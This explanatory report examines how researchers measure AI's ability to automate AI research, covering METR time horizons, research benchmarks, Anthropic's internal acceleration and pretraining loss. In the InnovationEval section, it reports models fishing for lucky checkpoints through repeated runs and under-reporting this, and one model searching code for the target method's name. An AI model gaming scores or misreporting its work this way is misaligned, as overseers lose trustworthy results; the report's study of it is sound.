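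## Testing whether AI can do the work of AI researchers

Keeping one field out of a model's training data would test only one ability. Toner and colleagues recommend testing both broad abilities that almost any demanding job requires and specific AI research tasks, to find out how close AI is to doing AI research. Both kinds of test should be leading indicators, because a model must be able to do a task before a company can rely on it to do so.

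The broad abilities are completing tasks that take people a long time, handling messy ones, and learning new facts and skills on the job. When the report came out, only the first had a well-established measure, METR's time horizon. Several groups have since built tests of learning on the job. In one of these, the Continual Learning Exam, the best agent finished less than a quarter of the multi-stage tasks.

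### How METR measures long tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate a time horizon:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task as fast as they can. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people needed one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task.
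2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR records how often it succeeds, after checking for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

One way to write the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 50% time horizon of four hours has a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is only one hour.

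Reliability matters because a research project has many steps. If a model has an 80% chance of success at each of ten separate tasks, it completes all ten about 11% of the time. At 50% each, it does so about once in a thousand attempts.

A time horizon describes only how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone, as people often assume. Agents usually complete a task several times faster than people do. METR times people who are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and an experienced employee might need less. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of about GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

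### The trend, and the shortage of hard tasks

In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about a working week, and the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every 3.6 months.

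That pace is faster than some observers expected. Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly, but the slowdown had not come by November.

Toner and colleagues think that a high degree of automation will probably require AI that can reliably complete tasks that take people several months. Three months of work is about 500 hours. Starting from 40 hours, time horizons would have to double between three and four times to reach that, which would take about 13 months at the current pace. Even then, AI would not be reliable, because it would fail at half of the tasks of that length.

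The wide interval for Mythos Preview reflects a shortage of hard tasks. To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. But METR (2026) noted in February that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that only 19 tasks in the suite took longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 completed 14 of those at least some of the time. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR also had only an estimate of the human time for many of the longest tasks. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

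New tasks are expensive because timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. Cotra also doubts that many tasks are naturally a year long, since most big software projects may be collections of few-week tasks that several people could do at the same time. A colleague at METR has therefore proposed measuring difficulty by how many days or weeks a large team would need.

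In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is getting harder even with the larger suite.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 changes the date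 at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

However, a tenfold increase in the horizon does not always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly each time the time a human needs doubles. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

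This may explain part of the growth in the year after March 2024, when Claude models passed through that easy range and their horizon doubled about every 2.7 months. It can't explain the following year, when the horizon started well above 30 minutes and rose eightfold, doubling every four months.

### Messy tasks

A task is messy if it is loosely specified, depends on a lot of context, involves other people or changing systems, or has results that are hard to measure. Choosing the next experiment for a team is messy in all these ways. METR's original tasks are mostly clean, with complete instructions and automatic scoring, because such tasks are much easier to build and repeat.

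In its first study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, the agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of scoring it automatically. Epoch AI found that recent progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

The report cites OpenAI's GDPval, which covers hundreds of tasks from 44 occupations, as an example of a test closer to messy work. But the model gets only one attempt at each task, so GDPval can't measure whether the model would ask the right question or improve its work in a second draft.

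Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the difference between clean and messy work is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the current pace horizons on real work would trail the benchmark by roughly a year and a half. Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer.

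The comparison is rough because Naam's benchmark horizons are extrapolations rather than measurements, and success in everyday use also depends on how well an employee explains the task. But a 33-fold difference is much bigger than the errors critics have found in METR's calculation. The choice of tasks seems to matter more than the statistics for predicting when AI can replace researchers.

### Engineering

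Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks of AI research on a ladder with four rungs: engineering, conducting experiments, ideas, and strategy. Tasks on higher rungs generally require more human experience and seem harder to automate.

The report cites three tests of engineering ability. SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and a bug report, then runs the project's own tests on the model's repair. RE-Bench, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, sets seven research engineering problems and compares agents directly with human experts. In PaperBench, agents try to recreate published AI research. All three involve software, although the report's engineering rung also includes chip design and running compute clusters.

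SWE-bench is no longer much use for comparing the best models. Their scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years, according to Anthropic. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version, had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that models had seen some of the problems during training and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A very high score can be a bad sign, because a model that passes a faulty test may have memorised the expected answer.

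METR still uses RE-Bench as part of its time-horizon suite. Anthropic has harder engineering tasks of its own. Mythos Preview completed two of three AI R&D tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

Anthropic also repeats one engineering test with every model it releases. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks for a version that runs as fast as possible and still passes the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

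The rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup in under a year is impressive, but the test is close to ideal for AI. The goal never changes, each attempt gets a numerical score, and the agent can try again immediately. The human figure is for a day's work, not the most a person could achieve. The 52-fold gain also depends on how slow the original code was, and engineers at an AI company have presumably already fixed most of the inefficient code in their important programs.

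### Conducting experiments

CORE-Bench, the report's example of a benchmark for experiments, has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. An agent receives a paper's code and data and has to reproduce its results. Anthropic reports that models succeeded at about 20% of the tasks in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

Reproducing a result with the authors' own code is a limited test of experimental skill, because someone else has already chosen the data, the comparison and the measure of success. PaperBench seems harder, although the report ranks it one level lower, since agents have to rebuild the research.

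*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could run their own experiments. Toner and Newman were among the coauthors. The team gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional computing credits. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was trained on.

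The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Before the test, nine of the eleven coauthors who answered the question predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The agents were much worse at choosing experiments. Both started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to those in the papers, but rejected them after tests on small datasets that the agents had written or selected by hand. In the near-copies example, this would be like testing the idea on a few dozen pages and concluding that near-copies never matter. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

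Toner and colleagues suggest timing how long AI takes to move from one rung to the next, to help predict when it will reach the top. The scores so far don't support such a prediction, because models saturated CORE-Bench faster than SWE-bench even though CORE-Bench is on a higher rung. The times seem to depend more on the particular tests than on the rungs.

### Ideas

Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy in January 2026. For ideas, they imagined a test in which an AI system finds ways to improve another model on some measure.

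*MLRC-Bench* (2025), a similar test, came out three months before the workshop and used seven machine learning research competitions. Agents had to propose new methods and make them work. The best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between the starting method and the top human competitors. A language model also rated how innovative the agents' ideas were, but its ratings didn't match how well the methods performed. *InnovatorBench* covers a wider range of language model research with 20 tasks, such as filtering data and designing rewards for reinforcement learning.

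In Anthropic's April 2026 project, Claude agents designed every experiment. The project studied weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. The project measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's own score and the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If these scores were 60 and 80, a method that brought the strong model to 70 would have closed half the gap.

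Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents that shared their findings closed 97%. On the example scale, those results would be 64.6 and 79.4. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute, while two people working 40-hour weeks would have put in about 80 hours. However, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases.

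In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test with a much less favorable result for AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results of InnovationEval, which measures whether AI can make a discovery comparable to one in a recent paper it has never seen. That recent paper introduced SDPO, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were each asked to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

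Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the rules allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even that part seems to have come from Sol's existing knowledge.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. If ten runs of the same method differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of one point, the best will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true level, which could look like a discovery. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own.

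A shortage of ideas only partly explains the poor scores. The agents apparently also had trouble making a delicate method work, which is surprising given the high scores on engineering tests. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 fell short of the original result even though they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

### Strategy

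Strategy includes choosing a direction, setting priorities and deciding when to give up on an approach. Anthropic tested a small version of this skill using records of its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher chose a direction that sent the work off course. Various Claude models saw only what had happened before each moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which saw how the session ended, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

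Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic selected moments when the human choice was poor. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like. A fair comparison would also include moments when the researcher chose well and Claude might have chosen badly.

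The improvement between models is better evidence, since they were all tested on the same moments. But with 129 cases, chance alone could move a score of 64% by about 8 points in either direction. The result also depends on how one Claude model judged another's proposals.

METR's November update tested scientific judgement more directly by asking models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The CSET report lists designing evaluations as part of a research scientist's job, so the models' failure to produce useful designs bears directly on whether AI could take over that job.

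Toner and colleagues had suggested testing strategy with an entire research campaign. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues comes close, although people supplied the research questions. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents could have kept working, since one had spent just over a third of its budget for using the model and the other about 40%. Across fifteen rounds, AI reviewers working for the agents never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than changing their approach.

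If AI reviewers can recognise good research, companies could use their scores to train agents to produce it. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers can tell good research from bad or would reject everything.

Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and found nearly all the same failures.

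Anonymous peer review would remove the reviewers' bias, but it is an unreliable test too. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 such papers has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

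### Why the results disagree

Agents closed 97% of a gap in one test of ideas and achieved at most 15% of a gain in another. Part of the explanation is that the tests compare AI with very different human achievements:

| Test | Best AI result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *MLRC-Bench* | 9.3% of the gap closed | Top competitors, 100% |
| Anthropic, weak-to-strong supervision | 97% of the gap closed | Two researchers in about a week, 23% |
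| InnovationEval, without knowledge of the paper | 15% of the gain | A finished, published method, 100% |
| Anthropic, next step | Better choice in 64% of cases | Choices that had gone wrong |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 2 and 1 out of 6 | The standard of a leading conference |

The SDPO paper presented a method that worked. Nobody knows how many other researchers tried to improve the same kind of training and failed. InnovationEval therefore compares an agent's attempt with a human success, whereas Anthropic compared its agents with what two people managed in a week. If Epoch AI gave several researchers the same starting code and 3,000 hours of chip time, some of them might also achieve less than 15% of SDPO's gain. That experiment would show much more clearly how the agents compare with a typical researcher.

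Fixed scoring helps agents because they can try many variations and keep whatever raises the score. The agents in the weak-to-strong project had such a score, but those in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and they set too low a standard. A score isn't enough, though. The agents in InnovationEval also had one, but they had to beat a method that people had already improved a great deal, so there were probably fewer easy gains. Agents can also cheat to raise a score. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, perhaps because their agents had no single score to raise.

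The choice of problem also matters. Weak-to-strong supervision has a clear starting point and target, and Anthropic could run the experiments on fairly small models. Many questions in AI research lack these advantages. A company can also choose which projects to publish, and has little reason to publicise one in which its agents achieved nothing.

Success on small models may not carry over to large ones. A search over many variations can find a method that works well for one set of models and data but helps little elsewhere, which may explain why the weak-to-strong result transferred imperfectly. A method can speed up AI progress only if it works in the next big training run, so a score from a small model can overstate a discovery's practical value.

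A test of discovery based on public data stops working once the answer is in a model's training data. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on InnovationEval, but it searched the starting code for the term "SDPO", and Owen and Bye attribute its score mostly to memory. Epoch AI will therefore need new papers for new models. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by using unpublished work, but each paper is useful only until it is published, and experts need days to grade each attempt. Toner and colleagues had warned that realistic research environments are either public, and likely to end up in training data, or the private property of AI companies.

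The importance of the failures on the upper rungs depends on what frontier AI development mostly involves. If most progress comes from raising well-defined scores, agents could contribute a lot without being able to write a good paper. If it depends on choosing questions and noticing when an approach has failed, the rejected papers are better evidence of what agents can contribute than the 52-fold speed-up. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much progress comes from each kind of work, and no benchmark can measure it.

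## Measuring the speed-up inside AI companies

No benchmark can show how much AI speeds up a company's research, so Toner and colleagues also list seven signs to look for inside the companies. They marked the signs that seemed especially easy to collect in January 2026 and those that would be especially valuable. Companies and outside researchers have since published something on all seven:

| Sign | Marked as | Published by early December 2026 |
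|---|---|---|
| How a company divides its R&D spending | – | OpenAI's spending on agents per researcher |
| Whom it hires and lays off | – | Wilmers and colleagues on hiring at Anthropic |
| Size and sophistication of the tasks it delegates to AI | Valuable | Anthropic's share of AI-led work; OpenAI's figures on how often people step in |
| Which tasks AI R&D involves | – | OpenAI's agent output by type of work; Anthropic's totals, without the categories |
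| Gap between internal and public models | Easy | Scores of some unreleased Anthropic models |
| Pace of AI R&D progress | Easy and valuable | METR's assessment of Anthropic; pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Researchers' impressions | Easy and valuable | Staff polls and interviews at Anthropic; a survey at OpenAI |

Many of these figures are not the ones Toner and colleagues proposed. On spending, for example, they suggested comparing the compute used for experiments designed by AI with the compute used for experiments designed by people. No company appears to have released this ratio, which would indicate how far managers trust AI to decide what to test.

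There is more evidence about delegated tasks. Anthropic has published how often Claude completes tasks in staff coding sessions without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. However, another Claude model judged the sessions, and engineers may have changed which problems they delegated as they learned what Claude could do.

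All seven signs reflect real use, which benchmarks don't, but they tend to show a change only after it has happened. Hiring may be the slowest to show it, because if AI took over research quickly, it could sideline employees before the company changed whom it hired or laid off.

The AI governance research organisation GovAI proposes further metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. One is the capital share of R&D spending, the fraction spent on things like computers rather than staff. If a company spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on researchers, the capital share is 60%. This share should rise as AI takes over researchers' work, but it also rises when a company buys more chips for its next training run. Interpreting it therefore requires a breakdown of what the chips are for.

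GovAI also suggests recording how researchers divide their time and counting incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. Besides the pace of research, GovAI wants to know whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and whether people can still oversee research as it accelerates. Most of the seven signs in the CSET report don't address either question.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

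METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside measurement of the pace of progress. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude free of charge, mostly for data analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not try any unreleased models and had not asked to.

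The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines scores from many benchmarks to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. This puts old and new models on the same scale even if they were tested on mostly different benchmarks.

METR then compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose after that. It dated unreleased models by the day most employees got access to them. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, so Anthropic made roughly two years of its former progress in one. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) puts the later rate at 29 points a year, so the earlier rate was about 15.

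The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include or how to space the scale. Spacing matters because a 10-point gain near the top of the scale may not represent the same improvement as one near the bottom. When METR varied such choices, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

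When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The first would make 1.9 an overestimate.

METR based its conclusion on several kinds of evidence, including the index's figure of 1.9 and some evidence it could not publish. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 times or three times would not surprise them.

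### Other reasons for a steeper slope

A doubling of the slope does not show what caused it. Epoch AI's index had already begun rising faster once, in 2024, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which companies train with a lot of reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

The blogger nostalgebraist uses that earlier acceleration to challenge the usual reading of METR's result. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, the blogger points out that only OpenAI's models sped up in 2024. Anthropic's models kept to their old trend until late 2025 and then sped up by about the same factor, so each company doubled its pace once. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

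This objection is strong because OpenAI's staff also use coding agents heavily. If agents had caused Anthropic's doubling, one would expect OpenAI's pace to have doubled a second time, and nostalgebraist sees no sign of that in the index. METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, and its claim that AI is now the main cause applies to October 2026.

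Scores may also have jumped. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that the data fitted quite well if scores jumped when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. Such a jump might come from training a bigger model and would not happen every year. METR considered whether a jump alone could explain the data, but thought a lasting change more plausible because the newest unreleased models had continued the steeper trend. A jump followed by a more modest acceleration is harder to rule out.

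Finally, Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In that case, part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal.

### How METR arrived at 80%

METR's estimate that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration is, by its own account, a subjective guess. Data on training compute first made METR confident that Anthropic had not sped up by expanding its training runs faster than before. The remaining possible causes were AI, extra staff, better methods that people had found on their own, and other changes inside the company.

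In interviews, Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed to the speed-up. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. METR considered these accounts alongside internal evidence that it was not allowed to describe, and concluded that AI had become the largest cause during 2026.

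The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore makes progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. If the pace actually rose only to 1.4, the same share implies a pace of 1.08 without AI, so AI makes progress about 1.3 times as fast.

Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further over the next year, and Mowshowitz adds that it saw no strong diminishing returns. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life". If the speed-up so far has come mostly from AI helping people, AI that could do those parts alone might add to it.

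This finding is hard to evaluate because Anthropic withheld the details about bottlenecks. A bottleneck may also be invisible until a company reaches it. Anthropic could have enough compute to test its researchers' ideas today but too little once agents produce five times as many ideas.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR could state its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and list in general terms what they covered. They included the following:

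- important intermediate measures of progress
- estimates of how quickly Anthropic's methods were improving
- details of bottlenecks and forecasts

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

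The reason is plausible, since a competitor would learn a lot from knowing which methods had worked. But it also means that the evidence becomes more sensitive as AI speeds up research more. Readers have to trust METR, and METR says they have to do so more than would be ideal. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

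METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which would have helped answer one of GovAI's questions. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

An earlier disclosure shows how much can depend on wording. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident of this than before, because models were nearing perfect scores on its most concrete tests. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of a speed-up of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the overall speed-up had plausibly passed two times.

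METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than the public "less than two". The public statement may have been accurate, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

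### The models outsiders can't use

People who follow only public releases will see this acceleration late. Anthropic's staff were already estimating what they could do with Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, and the company's charts show the date of internal access separately from the release date. Between those two dates, a model can help build its successor while the public is still using an older one.

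Toner and colleagues expected this gap to be easy to measure. In principle, a company need only disclose two dates for each model, when employees started using it and when the public could. METR's graph has nearly this information for Anthropic. It shows unreleased models under code names, with their scores and internal dates. Two of them have the same dates as public models, with scores that differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay treated each pair as versions of the same underlying model and calculated that the difference was worth about three weeks of progress.

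The capability gap between a company's internal and public models can widen even if the delay between their releases stays the same. Suppose employees always get a new model three months before the public. When scores rose by 15 points a year, the internal model was nearly 4 points ahead, but at 29 points a year it is more than 7 points ahead. Companies would need to disclose scores as well as dates for outsiders to notice the change.

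Toner and colleagues note that a company might hold a model back to keep an advantage in research. It may also delay a release for safety testing or because the model costs too much to run for millions of customers. A longer delay before release is therefore not good evidence of faster research unless the company explains the delay.

### Pretraining loss and effective compute

Capability indices depend on which tests go into them. A simpler measure is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge collection of text. Loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen:

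loss = −average of ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss for that fragment is 0.11 if the model gave it a 90% chance, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%. Companies also report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

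Loss falls when a company uses more compute for training, and also when it finds better methods. Effective compute separates the two. Suppose a company needed 100 units of compute to reach a certain loss in January, but only 50 in July. Better methods have doubled its effective compute. If it has also tripled the compute it uses for training, its effective compute has grown sixfold. The doubling is more relevant to measuring AI R&D, because the tripling only required money.

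OpenAI published its loss record on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) explained that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

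If OpenAI calculates loss in the usual way, GPT-3.5 gave the correct fragment a typical probability of 37%, and the model with a loss of 0.76 gave it 47%. This improvement is larger than it looks, because most fragments of code are easy to predict and much of the remaining loss comes from places where prediction requires understanding what the programmer is trying to do.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the record. They found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in about five or six months.

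The factor of seven is large partly because the earlier rate was low. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. The fitted line falls by about the same amount from 2022 to early 2026, so OpenAI's base models seem to have improved very little on this measure for almost three years after GPT-4.

In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) offers an explanation for this pattern that doesn't require AI help. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's explanation, once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply all the improvements found in the meantime and use its accumulated compute for several larger training runs. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but calls it the hypothesis that others have to beat.

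If OpenAI is working through a backlog, the fall in loss should slow when the backlog is gone, whereas it should continue or get steeper if AI is finding better training methods. If OpenAI published the compute used for each model, outsiders could calculate effective compute and get an answer sooner. If the newest models used far more compute, better methods would have contributed less to the fall in loss.

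It is also unclear what the falling loss means for users. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. In a note of 5 December, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output. Capability tests let a model write out long reasoning before it answers, but loss measures each prediction by itself. A model could get much better at prediction but gain less from reasoning than its predecessors did, so its test scores would rise no faster than usual. METR offers this only as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its main research.

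Anthropic released its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. This is a serious gap, because a record of pretraining loss would not have shown either company's earlier acceleration if nostalgebraist is right that reasoning training caused both.

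### What developers believe about their own speed

Asking researchers for their impressions takes less effort than any of these measurements, and Toner and colleagues rated it easy and valuable. They also warned that impressions can mislead, citing a 2025 METR trial. In that trial, experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

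The developers took about 20% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had saved them about 20% of their time. On a task that would take an hour without AI, they would need about 72 minutes and think they had needed 48, overestimating their speed by a factor of 1.5.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's data were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others withheld tasks that they expected AI to speed up.

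For example, suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would cut the total from 10 hours to 7.5, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds from the trial three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the other seven take 7 hours without AI and 6 with it, so the measured saving is only 14%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Some developers now ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. If three tasks run side by side for two hours, each takes two hours by the clock, but the developer has spent only two hours on all three.

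METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models speed developers up materially, and probably by more than the raw data suggest. So the slowdown measured in early 2025 no longer applies to current tools. Developers may still misjudge their own speed, because neither trial gives any reason to think they have become better at judging it.

This makes Anthropic's staff estimates hard to interpret. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The estimate covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, a limit meant to exclude extra work of low value. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

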